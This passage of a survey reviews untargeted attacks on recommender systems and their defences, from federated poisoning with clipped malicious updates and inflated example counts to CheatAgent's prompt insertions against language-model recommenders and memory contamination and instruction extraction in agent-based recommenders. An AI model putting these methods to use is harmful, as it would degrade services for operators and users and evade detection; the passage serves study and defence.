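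The server never sees the data on users' devices, so it cannot check whether an update was computed from that data. Suppose ten devices with equal weight each send a change to one number in an item's embedding. Nine honest devices send +0.01 and a malicious one sends −0.50. The average is −0.041, so the number falls even though nine of the ten devices sent increases. A fake rating must be between one and five stars, but an update can be any size unless the server limits it.

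The attacker also receives the current item embeddings whenever the server picks a malicious device, so it needs no surrogate model to learn them. Other users' data and embeddings remain hidden. The attack must continue throughout training because each update has only a small effect, and updates from honest devices keep counteracting it. If 1% of devices are malicious and the server picks 50 at random each round, about 40% of rounds include at least one malicious device.

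### Training on misleading examples

A malicious device can produce a harmful update by running the normal training program on false examples. *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the common technique of training recommenders on hard negatives, which are items the user did not choose but the model ranks highly. Hard negatives teach the model to make fine distinctions, but the very hardest are often items the user would have liked had they come across them, and training the model to rank these low makes it worse.

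Each malicious device in FedAttack has an ordinary-looking user profile. In every round, it goes through four steps:

1. Compute the user's embedding from the profile.
2. Find the items whose embeddings match it best, and label them as not chosen.
3. Find the items that match it worst, and label them as chosen.
4. Pair the two groups at random, compute the gradient of the BPR loss and send it.

These pairs are especially powerful because BPR makes its largest adjustments when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order. A pair whose "chosen" item trails by 2 points changes the embeddings about seven times as much as one whose chosen item leads by 2.

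Wu and colleagues tested FedAttack on MovieLens-1M and on Amazon ratings of beauty products. They attacked NCF and BERT4Rec, a model that predicts a user's next item from the order of their earlier choices. They hid one item per user and measured the hit ratio (HR@5), the share of users whose hidden item appears in their top-5 list.

| Victim | Dataset | HR@5 before | 1% malicious | 2% malicious | 5% malicious |
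|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | MovieLens-1M | 0.0135 | −8% | −14% | −19% |
| NCF | Amazon Beauty | 0.0125 | −10% | −14% | −22% |
| BERT4Rec | MovieLens-1M | 0.0550 | −7% | −12% | −17% |

The losses in accuracy are consistent but small in absolute terms. On MovieLens-1M, NCF put the hidden item in the top five for about 82 of 6,040 users, and the attack with 1% malicious devices reduced that number by about seven. Simply swapping the labels of chosen and unchosen items had a smaller effect, and with 1% malicious devices it slightly improved NCF's accuracy.

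The table leaves out BERT4Rec on Amazon Beauty because the published scores contain an error. NDCG@5 (0.0161) is higher than the hit ratio, HR@5 (0.0159), which is impossible with one hidden item per user.

FedAttack needs realistic profiles, which Wu and colleagues suggest an attacker could get by hacking genuine users' devices. The attacker must also know much of the catalogue. The attack still worked well with a random 60% of the items, but a much smaller selection contained too few extreme examples.

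### Pulling item embeddings together

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings*, dropped the false examples and computed harmful gradients directly. Their attack, ClusterAttack, pulls item embeddings into a few dense clusters, so that the recommender can hardly tell the items in a cluster apart. A malicious device first divides the item embeddings into $K$ clusters with k-means. It then computes the within-cluster loss

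$$L_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{v_j \in C_i} \lVert v_j - c_i \rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ is a cluster, $c_i$ is its centre and $v_j$ is the embedding of an item in it. The gradient for item $j$ is $2(v_j - c_i)$. The server subtracts a fraction of this from the embedding, which moves the item towards the centre of its cluster.

Two items with similar embeddings must have similar scores for every user, since

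$$|e_u \cdot v_i - e_u \cdot v_j| \le \lVert e_u \rVert\, \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert$$

Moving the items in a cluster closer together makes their scores more similar but does not by itself change their ranking. Suppose a user's scores for four items in one cluster are 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, and the attack moves each item nine tenths of the way to the cluster's centre. All four scores move towards their mean of 0.55 but stay in the same order. The order changes once other updates disturb the scores a little, as they do in every round of training.

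| Item | Disturbance | Normal score | Normal score, disturbed | Score after attack | Score after attack, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.585 | 0.545 |
| B | +0.03 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.565 | 0.595 |
| C | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.535 | 0.515 |
| D | +0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.515 | 0.565 |

The disturbances leave the order at A, B, C, D without the attack, but change it to B, D, A, C with the attack. If A is the user's only relevant item, it falls from first place to third and NDCG falls from 1 to 0.5. When there are several clusters, items in different clusters can also change places without any disturbance, because they move towards different centres.

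Very large gradients would be easy to spot, so the attack clips them. Each malicious device also computes honest gradients from its own data. From these, the attacker calculates the mean length $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of an honest gradient for one item. The limit for each harmful gradient is

$$b = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where the device draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 3 for each item. If $\mu$ is 0.10, $\sigma$ is 0.02 and $\lambda$ is 1.5, the limit is 0.13. A harmful gradient of length 0.52 then shrinks to a quarter of its length but keeps its direction.

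A single cluster would make all scores alike, but a few malicious devices may be too weak to pull every item to one point. ClusterAttack therefore adjusts the number of clusters, $K$, during training. After each round of attack, it updates a moving average of the within-cluster loss and counts how often that average has risen and fallen. When rises outnumber falls by 100, the task is too hard and $K$ increases to $K + \sqrt{K_{\max} - K}$. When falls outnumber rises by 100, $K$ decreases to $K - \sqrt{K - K_{\min}}$. Both results are rounded down. With limits of 1 and 50, an attack that starts with two clusters and makes no progress moves to eight. If it then makes progress, it drops to five. In tests on MovieLens-1M, adjusting $K$ did more damage than keeping it fixed, whichever number the attack started with.

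Yu and colleagues made 1% of users malicious and ranked each hidden item against all items the user had not chosen. SASRec is another model that uses the order of a user's choices. The comparison attack in the last column adds noise opposite in direction to the average honest gradient.

| Victim | Dataset | HR@5 before | ClusterAttack | FedAttack | Opposite noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | MovieLens-1M | 0.0355 | −31% | −5% | −14% |
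| Matrix factorization | Gowalla | 0.0252 | −34% | −6% | −16% |
| SASRec | MovieLens-1M | 0.1081 | −39% | −7% | −17% |
| SASRec | Gowalla | 0.0325 | −32% | −6% | −14% |

Halving the share of malicious devices to 0.5% halved the loss for matrix factorization on MovieLens-1M, to 15%. ClusterAttack does far more damage than FedAttack partly because it can change every item's embedding in each update, while FedAttack changes only the embeddings of items in its false examples. This could also make ClusterAttack easier to detect, because an honest device mostly changes the embeddings of items in its own training examples. A server could look for devices that substantially change embeddings across the whole catalogue.

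### Distorting a news recommender

News recommenders cannot rely on a separate embedding for each item number, because new articles have no clicks yet. Instead, a news model usually computes an article's embedding from its text, and a user model combines the embeddings of the articles a person has clicked. *UA-FedRec* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attacks both models and the weights the server uses to average clients' updates.

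To damage the news model, a malicious device finds the most similar and least similar article for each article it knows. It then trains the news model to minimise

$$L_n = \sum_i \lVert n_i - n_i^{\text{far}} \rVert^2 - \lVert n_i - n_i^{\text{near}} \rVert^2$$

where $n_i$ is the embedding of article $i$. This pulls unrelated articles together and pushes related ones apart, so that a reader of articles about video games might get more war reports and fewer game reviews. As in ClusterAttack, the device clips the resulting update to a plausible length.

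For the user model, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of honest updates from the malicious devices' own data. For each parameter, the malicious devices then send $\mu - \lambda\,\text{sign}(\mu)\,\sigma$, with $\lambda$ usually set to 3. If honest updates to a parameter average +0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the malicious devices send −0.13.

Finally, the malicious device exaggerates how many training examples it has. On MIND, a public dataset from Microsoft's news site, devices had 3.14 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 3.00. The malicious device reports 12, which is the mean plus three standard deviations. If the other 49 devices are average, this raises its weight from 2% to about 7%. The false number is not suspicious in itself, since one genuine user had 62 examples.

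Yi and colleagues measured the damage with AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a clicked article above an unclicked one. Guessing gives 50. On MIND, two news recommenders, NRMS and LSTUR, each had an AUC of 66.7 before the attack. When 1% of devices were malicious, AUC fell to 55.8 for NRMS and 54.3 for LSTUR, so the models lost about two thirds to three quarters of their advantage over guessing. On data from Microsoft's news app, they lost about 40% of it. The attack needs little knowledge of the catalogue. When the attacker knew only 10% of the articles in MIND, AUC for NRMS still fell to 56.0.

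Distorting the similarities between articles caused much more of the damage than reversing the user model's updates, which made little difference once the article embeddings were wrong. FedAttack had almost no effect on these recommenders. Yi and colleagues attribute this to FedAttack's reliance on a separate embedding for each item, which news models lack.

### Robust aggregation and unusual tastes

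A server can try to limit the harm through robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule that extreme updates affect less. The median takes the middle value across updates for each number, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Norm bounding shortens any update that exceeds a set length.

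In the earlier example with ten devices, the median is +0.01 and the malicious update has no effect, but the example assumes that honest devices agree. In a federated recommender, each device usually holds one person's data, and people's tastes differ. Someone who watches only silent films sends an update unlike almost anyone else's. So does a new user with three unrelated films in their history, because the model can't yet predict what they will choose next. When Wu and colleagues plotted the updates sent during a simulated attack, many of the outliers came from honest devices, while FedAttack's updates lay among the normal ones. Yu and colleagues found the same for ClusterAttack.

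A rule that discards unusual updates removes much of what the model should learn about people with unusual tastes. The table gives AUC for NRMS on MIND. Yi and colleagues did not test their attack against the three rules that lowered accuracy too much even without an attack.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | UA-FedRec, 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Norm bounding | 66.9 | 57.0 |
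| Multi-Krum | 65.8 | 60.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 63.6 | Not tested |
| Krum | 57.0 | Not tested |
| Median | 56.1 | Not tested |

Using the median lowers accuracy almost as much as the attack does. Norm bounding does not lower accuracy, but it gives little protection because the attacker has already clipped the harmful updates. Multi-Krum is the best compromise on MIND, where it prevents about 40% of the accuracy loss from the attack. On the news app data, it lowers AUC for NRMS from 65.1 to 62.5 without an attack, and UA-FedRec lowers it further to 61.0.

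Wu's and Yu's teams report similar results for film recommendations. Using the median, trimmed mean or Krum lowered accuracy considerably even without an attack, and no rule they tested stopped FedAttack or ClusterAttack. Wu's team also trained a detector on examples of malicious gradients, which few real operators would have. The detector weakened FedAttack, which still did more damage than the other attacks.

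### Spreading the embeddings evenly

Yu and colleagues designed a defence called UNION, in which every honest device also trains on a task that spreads item embeddings evenly through space. Honest updates then share this effect, however unusual a user's tastes are, so an update that concentrates the embeddings stands out.

For each item $v_i$ in a user's history, the device picks another item $v_i^+$ from the same history and $P = 15$ random items $v_j^-$ from outside it. It adds the following loss to its usual one:

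$$L_{\text{cl}} = -\sum_i \ln \frac{e^{v_i \cdot v_i^+}}{e^{v_i \cdot v_i^+} + \sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{v_i \cdot v_j^-}}$$

The loss is low when $v_i$ is close to the item from the same history and far from the random items. Because the random items can come from anywhere in the catalogue, training pushes embeddings apart in all directions.

The server then checks each update separately:

1. Apply the update to a copy of the item embeddings.
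2. Draw 500 items at random and calculate the average squared distance between pairs of them.
3. Use a statistical test to decide whether the averages for all the updates form one group or more.
4. If there is more than one group, split the updates into two groups and discard the smaller one.

After this, the server can still apply another rule to the remaining updates. The table shows how much HR@5 fell for matrix factorization on MovieLens-1M, compared with a model with no attack or defence.

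| Defence | ClusterAttack, 1% malicious | ClusterAttack, 5% malicious | FedAttack, 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 45% | 10% |
| UNION and Multi-Krum | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| UNION and norm bounding | 3% | 6% | 2% |

Attackers can read the training program on their own devices, so they would know about the additional task. Yu and colleagues tried a version of ClusterAttack that also performs this task. When 1% of devices were malicious, HR@5 fell by less than 1%, because the attacker was trying to concentrate and spread the same embeddings at once.

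This is strong evidence that UNION stops ClusterAttack, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attack designed to evade UNION. The server checks only how far apart the item embeddings are. An attacker could rotate all of them by the same angle around the origin, which keeps every distance the same but changes the items' scores for users whose embeddings stay the same. Honest devices would gradually adapt to the rotation, so the damage might be small or temporary, but Yu and colleagues did not test such an attack. They also give detailed results for only one model and one dataset.

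UNION may also be hard to combine with strong privacy protection. Mi and colleagues describe federated recommenders that encrypt updates because even a gradient can reveal what a person has clicked. If the server cannot read individual updates, it cannot measure how each one changes the distances. The survey also mentions two defences that assess what users or devices contribute to the model. GuardCQ uses these assessments to detect malicious interactions, while ConDA uses them with decentralised voting to combine updates.

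### Items with few honest updates

Robust aggregation has another weakness, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, analysed. In most federated learning, every device updates every parameter, so the median is safe as long as fewer than half the devices are malicious. In a recommender, only some devices update any given item. If $d$ honest devices and $m$ malicious ones send updates for an item, the malicious ones form a majority when

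$$\frac{m}{d + m} > \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when } d < m$$

In a dataset from the games platform Steam, 5% of devices is 197 accounts. About 97% of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, so 197 malicious accounts could outnumber the honest users of nearly every game. This may somewhat overstate the danger, because honest devices also send updates for items their users did not choose, which they use as negative examples. Still, a defence that tolerates 49% malicious devices in other federated systems can fail in a federated recommender at 5% or less.

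Zhang and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. They named it Spattack, but it is different from the attack in *Spattack*, which promotes items to chosen groups of users. In the strongest version, the attacker knows all the honest gradients, adds them up for each item and sends the negative of each sum. Under plain averaging, the honest and malicious gradients cancel out and the model stops learning. The table shows HR@5 for matrix factorization on MovieLens-1M, which was 0.312 without an attack or defence. Zhang and colleagues ranked each hidden item against only 100 random ones, so random guessing would score about 0.05.

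| Aggregation rule | 1% malicious | 3% malicious | 5% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.115 | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| Median | 0.296 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.259 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| Norm bounding | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.144 |

The median works well against 61 malicious devices but fails against 186, where it does worse than the plain average. When most updates for an item are malicious, the median ignores the honest ones, while the average still includes them. Norm bounding tolerates more malicious devices than the other defenses on this dataset. On the much sparser Steam data, however, HR@5 fell from 0.573 to 0.072 under norm bounding with only 1% malicious devices.

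A real attacker would not know everyone's gradients, so Zhang and colleagues also tested random noise, with every malicious device sending the same noise for all items. With 3% malicious devices and plain averaging, HR@5 on MovieLens-1M fell to 0.092, almost as low as under the fully informed attack. Defences helped more against noise than against the fully informed attack. On the smaller MovieLens-100K dataset, norm bounding prevented any loss in HR@5 with 5% malicious devices, though the score fell by about a third with 10%. Attackers can also be less conspicuous if each device changes no more items than the most active honest user does. With this limit, the fully informed attack on MovieLens-1M lowered HR@5 under median aggregation to 0.244 with 3% malicious devices and to 0.045 with 5%.

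Crude attacks look more dangerous in these results than in the earlier studies, but it is less clear how much damage ClusterAttack does in general. In tests by Zhang and colleagues with 3% malicious devices, ClusterAttack reduced HR@5 by only 2% on MovieLens-100K and 3% on MovieLens-1M, but by 26% on Steam. Yu and colleagues had measured a 31% loss on MovieLens-1M with a third as many malicious devices. The two groups used different training methods, numbers of devices per round and limits on the number of clusters. They also measured the damage differently. Zhang and colleagues ranked each hidden item against only 100 others. An item can fall many places in the full ranking and still stay in the top five of this smaller group, so their test may miss some of the disorder that ClusterAttack causes.

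An attack's effect also depends on when it starts. Zhang and colleagues usually began theirs in the first round, before the model had learned anything. When they waited until the model was partly trained, sending reversed gradients only stopped it from improving further, while sending random noise sharply lowered its accuracy.

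## Changing inputs to a trained recommender

An attacker who cannot influence training can still mount an evasion attack. In the main test of MultiAttack, for example, fake users altered only the victim's graph. Other attacks change the embeddings themselves, the text given to a language model, or the memories that newer recommenders store about users and items.

### Small changes to embeddings

The idea comes from image recognition, where changes to pixels that people do not notice can make a model mistake a panda for a gibbon. A click cannot change by a tiny amount, because a user either clicked or did not. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, explain that most research on recommenders therefore disturbs embeddings instead. The fast gradient sign method computes the disturbance in one step:

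$$\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_s J)$$

Here $s$ is the set of numbers to be changed, $J$ is the model's loss and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number's gradient, so every number moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss.

Many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose film A leads film B by 0.4 points for some user, and the films' embeddings have 100 numbers each and differ by 0.1 in every one. If the attacker shifts each of the user's 100 numbers by 0.05 in the direction that reduces A's lead, A loses 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.5 points and falls behind B. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the lead typically changes by only about 0.05 points.

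Anelli and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same contrast, in which changes computed from the gradient lowered the NDCG@100 of a matrix factorization model trained with BPR by 55%, while random changes of the same size lowered it by 10%. They also tested attacks that take several small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and limiting each number's total change to $\epsilon$. These attacks did more damage than a single step with the same limit. Adversarial training can remove up to 88% of the damage from a single step, but Anelli and colleagues conclude that recommenders need better protection against attacks with several steps.

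### Misleading a recommender that learns from rewards

Some recommenders themselves use reinforcement learning, treating each recommendation as an action and the user's response as a reward, and learning to maximise the total reward over time. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) attacks a recommender of this kind, and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Recommender Systems* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) extends the work. The attacked recommender finds products by following links through a graph that connects users and items, and it receives its current state as a set of embeddings. The attack adds $\delta$ to these embeddings, and $J$ is the loss of the recommender's critic.

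The table shows NDCG@10, in per cent, for beauty products on Amazon. The two papers report the same scores under attack but different scores without an attack (4.65 in the 2020 paper and 5.45 in the 2021 paper), so the last two columns give the change from each baseline.

| Attack | Size $\epsilon$ | NDCG@10 | Change from 4.65 | Change from 5.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the number with the largest gradient | 0.1 | 2.70 | −42% | −51% |
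| Fast gradient sign method | 0.5 | 2.83 | −39% | −48% |
| Move straight along the gradient | 1.0 | 4.57 | −2% | −16% |
| JSMA, which picks the most influential numbers | – | 2.98 | −36% | −45% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the nearest change of decision | – | 3.28 | −30% | −40% |

The lower starting score is probably the right one for comparison, because both papers describe the attack that moves straight along the gradient as having almost no effect. That attack's loss is 2% measured from the lower score and 16% from the higher one. From either starting score, the stronger attacks removed between about a third and a half of the recommender's NDCG.

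It is hard to explain why the straight-line attack is so weak. At the sizes in the table, its change is twice as long as the sign method's, and it follows the gradient, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest for small changes. Yet the attack stayed weak even when Wang and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to 20. They may have implemented it incorrectly, or the critic's loss may not predict the quality of the final list well.

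Larger changes generally did more damage, but the pattern varied between datasets. On the clothing dataset, the sign method did as much damage as the single-number attack only once $\epsilon$ passed 0.3. The sign method became less effective beyond 0.1 on the mobile phone dataset.

An attacker can also save effort by choosing when to act. Cao and colleagues attack only when the gap between the recommender's two highest action probabilities exceeds a threshold. They would attack if the probabilities were 0.70 and 0.10, but not if they were 0.31 and 0.30, because changing the recommender's choice between two actions rated almost equally would probably do little harm. With this rule, attacking a third to a half of the steps worked about as well as attacking all of them. Attacks at random times did less damage.

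Several of the attacks changed the recommender's choices in similar ways, so Wang and colleagues trained a detector on those choices. For beauty products, it detected 89% of the cases from the attack it was trained on and 87% of those from the sign method. When only 12% of the examples came from an attack, it detected 40% of the attacks.

A real attacker probably could not change these embeddings. Wang and colleagues suggest intercepting the traffic between users and the recommender, but that traffic normally contains clicks and searches, and the operator's own computers then look up the embeddings. Anyone able to alter embeddings on those computers could probably change the recommendations directly, without computing a gradient. Clicks are a poor substitute because each one adds the embedding of an existing item, so they cannot always move the input in the direction the gradient gives.

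Anelli and colleagues want to know whether a model's learned parameters are so fragile that a small change, such as an update when new users join, could sharply reduce its accuracy. They state that their experiments do not represent an intruder. The results help compare how fragile models are but provide little information about how likely an attack is.

### Inserting words and items into a prompt

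Recommenders built on language models offer a more accessible target, because part of their input is text or a list of items that outsiders can influence. Such a recommender receives a prompt that contains the operator's instructions, the user's identity and the user's earlier choices, and it answers with a recommendation. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CheatAgent*, describe an untargeted attack on these prompts, which they first presented at the KDD conference in 2024. The attacker may insert at most three words into the instructions or three items into the user's history. The aim is to maximise the recommender's loss:

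$$L(X,Y) = -\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} \ln p(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

$X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the item the user chose next, written as $|Y|$ pieces of text. If the item is one piece and its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the loss rises from 1.61 to 3.00.

CheatAgent uses a second language model to propose the insertions:

1. Hide each word or item in the prompt in turn and measure how much the loss rises. The places where it rises most are the most influential.
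2. Put a short list of adjustable numbers, called a prefix, in front of the attacking model's instructions. Try ten random prefixes, with ten proposed insertions for each, and keep the prefix that produced the most harmful insertion.
3. Generate new proposals and test them on the victim. Adjust the prefix so that proposals at least as harmful as the best one so far become more likely and the others less likely. Repeat this up to five times.
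4. Insert the proposal that raises the loss most, with a small bonus for keeping the prompt's meaning similar.

Suppose the victim gives the correct film a probability of 0.20. Hiding one film in the user's history lowers this to 0.08 and raises the loss by 0.92, while hiding another lowers it to 0.18 and raises the loss by 0.11. The attack inserts something next to the film that raised the loss more when hidden. For histories, Ning and colleagues found it more effective to hide two neighbouring items at a time and insert something between them.

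The attacker needs the victim's output probabilities but not its gradients. It computes gradients only for its own model, and updates only that model's prefix.

The main model attacked was P5, which refers to items by number and can assign the numbers in sequence or at random. The table shows how much the attacks changed HR@5 when the numbers were sequential. Without an attack, HR@5 was 0.212 on MovieLens-1M, 0.040 on LastFM and 0.142 on data from the shopping site Taobao.

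| Attack | MovieLens-1M | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items in random places | −3% | −2% | −12% |
| Random words in random places | −8% | +2% | −2% |
| Random insertions in influential places | −18% | −27% | −11% |
| Reinforcement learning with PPO | −9% | −27% | −3% |
| Genetic algorithm, insertions at the end | −61% | −39% | −9% |
| CheatAgent in random places | −37% | −52% | −11% |
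| CheatAgent without adjusting the prefix | −60% | −66% | −28% |
| CheatAgent | −71% | −70% | −31% |

A large part of the damage came from choosing the right places. Adjusting the prefix, the most elaborate part of the method, added 2 to 11 percentage points, so an attacker could skip it and keep most of the effect.

With random item numbers, CheatAgent lowered HR@5 by 58% on MovieLens-1M and 35% on Taobao, but by only 21% on LastFM, where several other attacks did better. Ning and colleagues attribute this to P5's poor accuracy on LastFM, which gave the attack little to learn from. The LastFM result must also rest on very few users, because all the published changes in HR@5 for this test are multiples of one fourteenth. This suggests that P5 placed the correct item in the top five for 14 users before the attack and 11 after it. By the same reasoning, the 70% loss with sequential numbers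 was a drop from 44 users to 13. The MovieLens-1M and Taobao results are therefore stronger evidence.

The second victim, TALLRec, answers yes or no when asked whether a user will like a film. Ning and colleagues tested CheatAgent against it on 1,000 user histories from MovieLens-1M and report that the attack worked here too, but they show the losses only in a chart.

### What CheatAgent's attacker must have

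Ning and colleagues call their setting black-box, but their attacker can do much that an ordinary user of a shop or streaming service cannot. The operator writes the instructions and normally keeps them secret. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call earlier studies that rely on direct access to the instructions "fundamentally ill-posed". *GuardAgent* (2026), a paper on detecting promotion attacks, limits its attacker to public data and visible recommendations for similar reasons.

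A service would also have to reveal the probability of each possible answer, but most show only a list of items. Services have good reason to keep these probabilities private, because the attack in *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) reconstructs users' prompts from the raw output scores behind them. Against TALLRec on film data, the attack scored 0.647 on a measure of how well it recovered the items in the prompt. This fell only slightly, to 0.625, after the researchers made the recommender much less accurate.

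Another difficulty is that the loss depends on $Y$, the item the user will choose next. A real attacker would have to guess this item, perhaps by treating the system's current top recommendation as correct, which would probably weaken the attack somewhat. The attack also needs many queries. With ten prefixes, ten proposals for each and three places, the second step alone takes 300 queries for one user's prompt.

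Adding items to a user's history is a more plausible attack than editing the instructions. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, suggest that an attacker could post products with enticing titles and pictures to get people to click on things they do not really want. But such a click would normally appear at the end of the history, and the attacker could not tailor it to each user, so the damage would probably be closer to that of the random insertions in the table than to CheatAgent's.

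Ning, Fan and Li's defence looks for items that do not fit the rest of a user's history. For example, if someone has clicked on a skirt, ties and heels, but few other shoppers combine ties with the other two, the system deletes the ties or replaces them with a more likely item. It repeats this cleaning several times and combines the resulting recommendations. They report that this considerably reduces the damage on three datasets. The cleaning may also remove genuine choices, such as when a person shops for a partner. Robust aggregation has a similar problem, because it discards honest updates from people with unusual tastes.

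Keeping the instructions secret is not a complete defence either. Zhao and colleagues have a language model guess the instructions from public user histories. They score the guesses, then combine and vary the best ones until the score stops improving. They train a surrogate model with the resulting instructions, some public data and a limited number of queries, and use it to plan an attack. They used this method to promote items by rewriting item text and adding fake users. An attacker could in principle run CheatAgent on such a surrogate, but Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the loss of quality would transfer to the victim.

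The models CheatAgent attacked are also old. P5 is built on T5, a language model published in 2020, and TALLRec on the first LLaMA, from 2023. Both language models are far behind those of 2026. In their 2026 survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues name language-model recommenders now in commercial use, including ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's Rufus. CheatAgent was not tested on any of them, so a 70% loss for P5 is a poor estimate of how much three inserted items would degrade a current system.

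### Recommenders made of communicating agents

Some newer recommenders represent every user and every item by an agent, which here means a language model with its own instructions and a memory written in ordinary language. AgentCF, the system that most attack studies use, learns as follows:

1. A user agent receives two items, one that the real person chose and one that they did not, and picks between them.
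2. The system compares the pick with the person's actual choice.
3. The language model rewrites the memories of the user and both items to account for the result. Researchers call this step reflection.

The language model reads the memories of the user and the candidate items, then ranks the candidates. Its parameters never change, so an attack on the memories changes only its input. But the effect can last, as in a poisoning attack. If a false statement enters a film's memory, the language model may copy it into the memory of the next user who encounters the film, and from there into the memories of other films.

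An early attack of this kind, *DrunkAgent* (2025), alters an item's description to bias the recommender's memory towards that item. Like most attacks on agent recommenders, it is evaluated by how much it promotes the item.

### How connections between agents affect an attack

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, studied how the connections between agents affect an attack. They ran AgentCF with 100 users from a small MovieLens dataset and varied the number of films each user agent considered per turn (one, two or three) and the size of the catalogue (200, 100 or 50 films). With a smaller catalogue, each film comes into contact with more users. In the main experiments, the attacker controlled a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents, a far larger share than in most attacks with fake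 users.

They adapted six attacks from research on other systems of communicating agents.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|
| CORBA | Spreads a message that copies itself and blocks agents | Contaminated memories, loss of service |
| NetSafe | Spreads misinformation | Contaminated memories |
| MAMA | Draws private details out of user agents | Leaked personal data |
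| MASLeak | Extracts instructions and the structure of the system | Leaked design information |
| TOMA | Plants marked content in well-connected items and tracks it | Contaminated memories, exposed connections |
| MASTER | Probes the system, then gives agents harmful personalities | Contaminated memories, leaked design information |

None of these experiments measured recommendation quality, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation. The experiments often involved planting an unusual idea, such as an obscure genre of theatre, and counting the honest agents that ended up with it in their memories. A contaminated memory may or may not make recommendations worse. CORBA comes closest to an untargeted attack because it is designed to stop the system from working.

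Contamination and leaks typically rose quickly and then levelled off. Considering more candidate films per turn usually made the early rise faster but did not always raise the final level. In the test with private data, considering two films instead of one clearly increased the leaks, while adding a third made almost no difference to the final number. MASLeak extracted information fastest with three films but eventually extracted the most with two.

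For this reason, Hu and colleagues argue that a single success rate is not enough. A measurement after two turns can rank systems differently from one after twenty. Averaging over users and items hides a further difference. Suppose an attack contaminates 10% of user memories and 50% of item memories in one system, and 30% of each in another. If users and items are equally numerous, both systems have a rate of 30%, but they need different defences. Hu and colleagues name eight influences on the result that researchers should consider when they report it:

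- the number of candidates per turn
- how concentrated the catalogue is
- the stage of the attack
- whether the victims are users or items
- where the attacker's agents are
- the style of the attack
- the language model
- the task and its instructions

An attack's effect depended heavily on its style and also on where it entered. Misspellings and similar changes to an item's text mostly disappeared when the language model rewrote the memory in its own words, but false ideas survived. A version of DrunkAgent that began with items reached users directly and then spread back to other items. A version of CheatAgent that began with user memories reached items but had trouble spreading to other users. This version of CheatAgent tested how far planted ideas spread, so its results don't measure the accuracy losses that the original caused.

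Systems built on newer language models were harder to attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models encode more knowledge about the world and so have more chances to correct false statements when they rewrite a memory. This difference is another reason to doubt that results from P5 apply to current systems.

More connections can therefore help as well as harm, because they also bring an agent into contact with more honest agents. Hu and colleagues express this with a formula borrowed from the study of epidemics. For user agents, the predicted odds of contamination are

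$$R_U = \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^k}{(1-\alpha)\,k\,\gamma + r}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of item agents that the attacker controls, $k$ is the number of candidates per turn, $\gamma$ measures recovery through honest contacts and $r$ measures other recovery. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the chance of meeting at least one malicious item in a turn is 25% for one candidate, 44% for two and 58% for three. If agents recover only in other ways ($\gamma = 0$), the odds of contamination rise in the same proportion. If they recover only through honest contacts ($r = 0$), the odds fall, from $0.33/\gamma$ for one candidate to $0.26/\gamma$ for three.

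The formula predicted some outcomes much better than others, even though Hu and colleagues had fitted $\gamma$ and $r$ to each attack. They consider it too simple because it leaves out contamination that victims pass on.

The four defences they tested also worked unevenly. G-Safeguard learns to recognise malicious agents from labelled examples and cuts their outgoing links. It reduced contamination among users in every setting but hardly protected items in the least connected systems. BlindGuard, which looks for unusual agents and needs no labelled attacks, helped items only when the catalogue was smallest, possibly because honest items differ so much in how many users they meet. T-Guard, which restricts suspicious agents, slowed TOMA and lowered its final level, most of all with three candidates.

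All these results come from one small dataset. Changing the number of candidates also changed the agents' task from a yes-or-no judgement to a choice or a ranking. Another language model labelled which memories were contaminated, and Hu and colleagues did not fully check its labels against human ones or test whether the differences hold across repeated runs.

### Corrupting shared reflection

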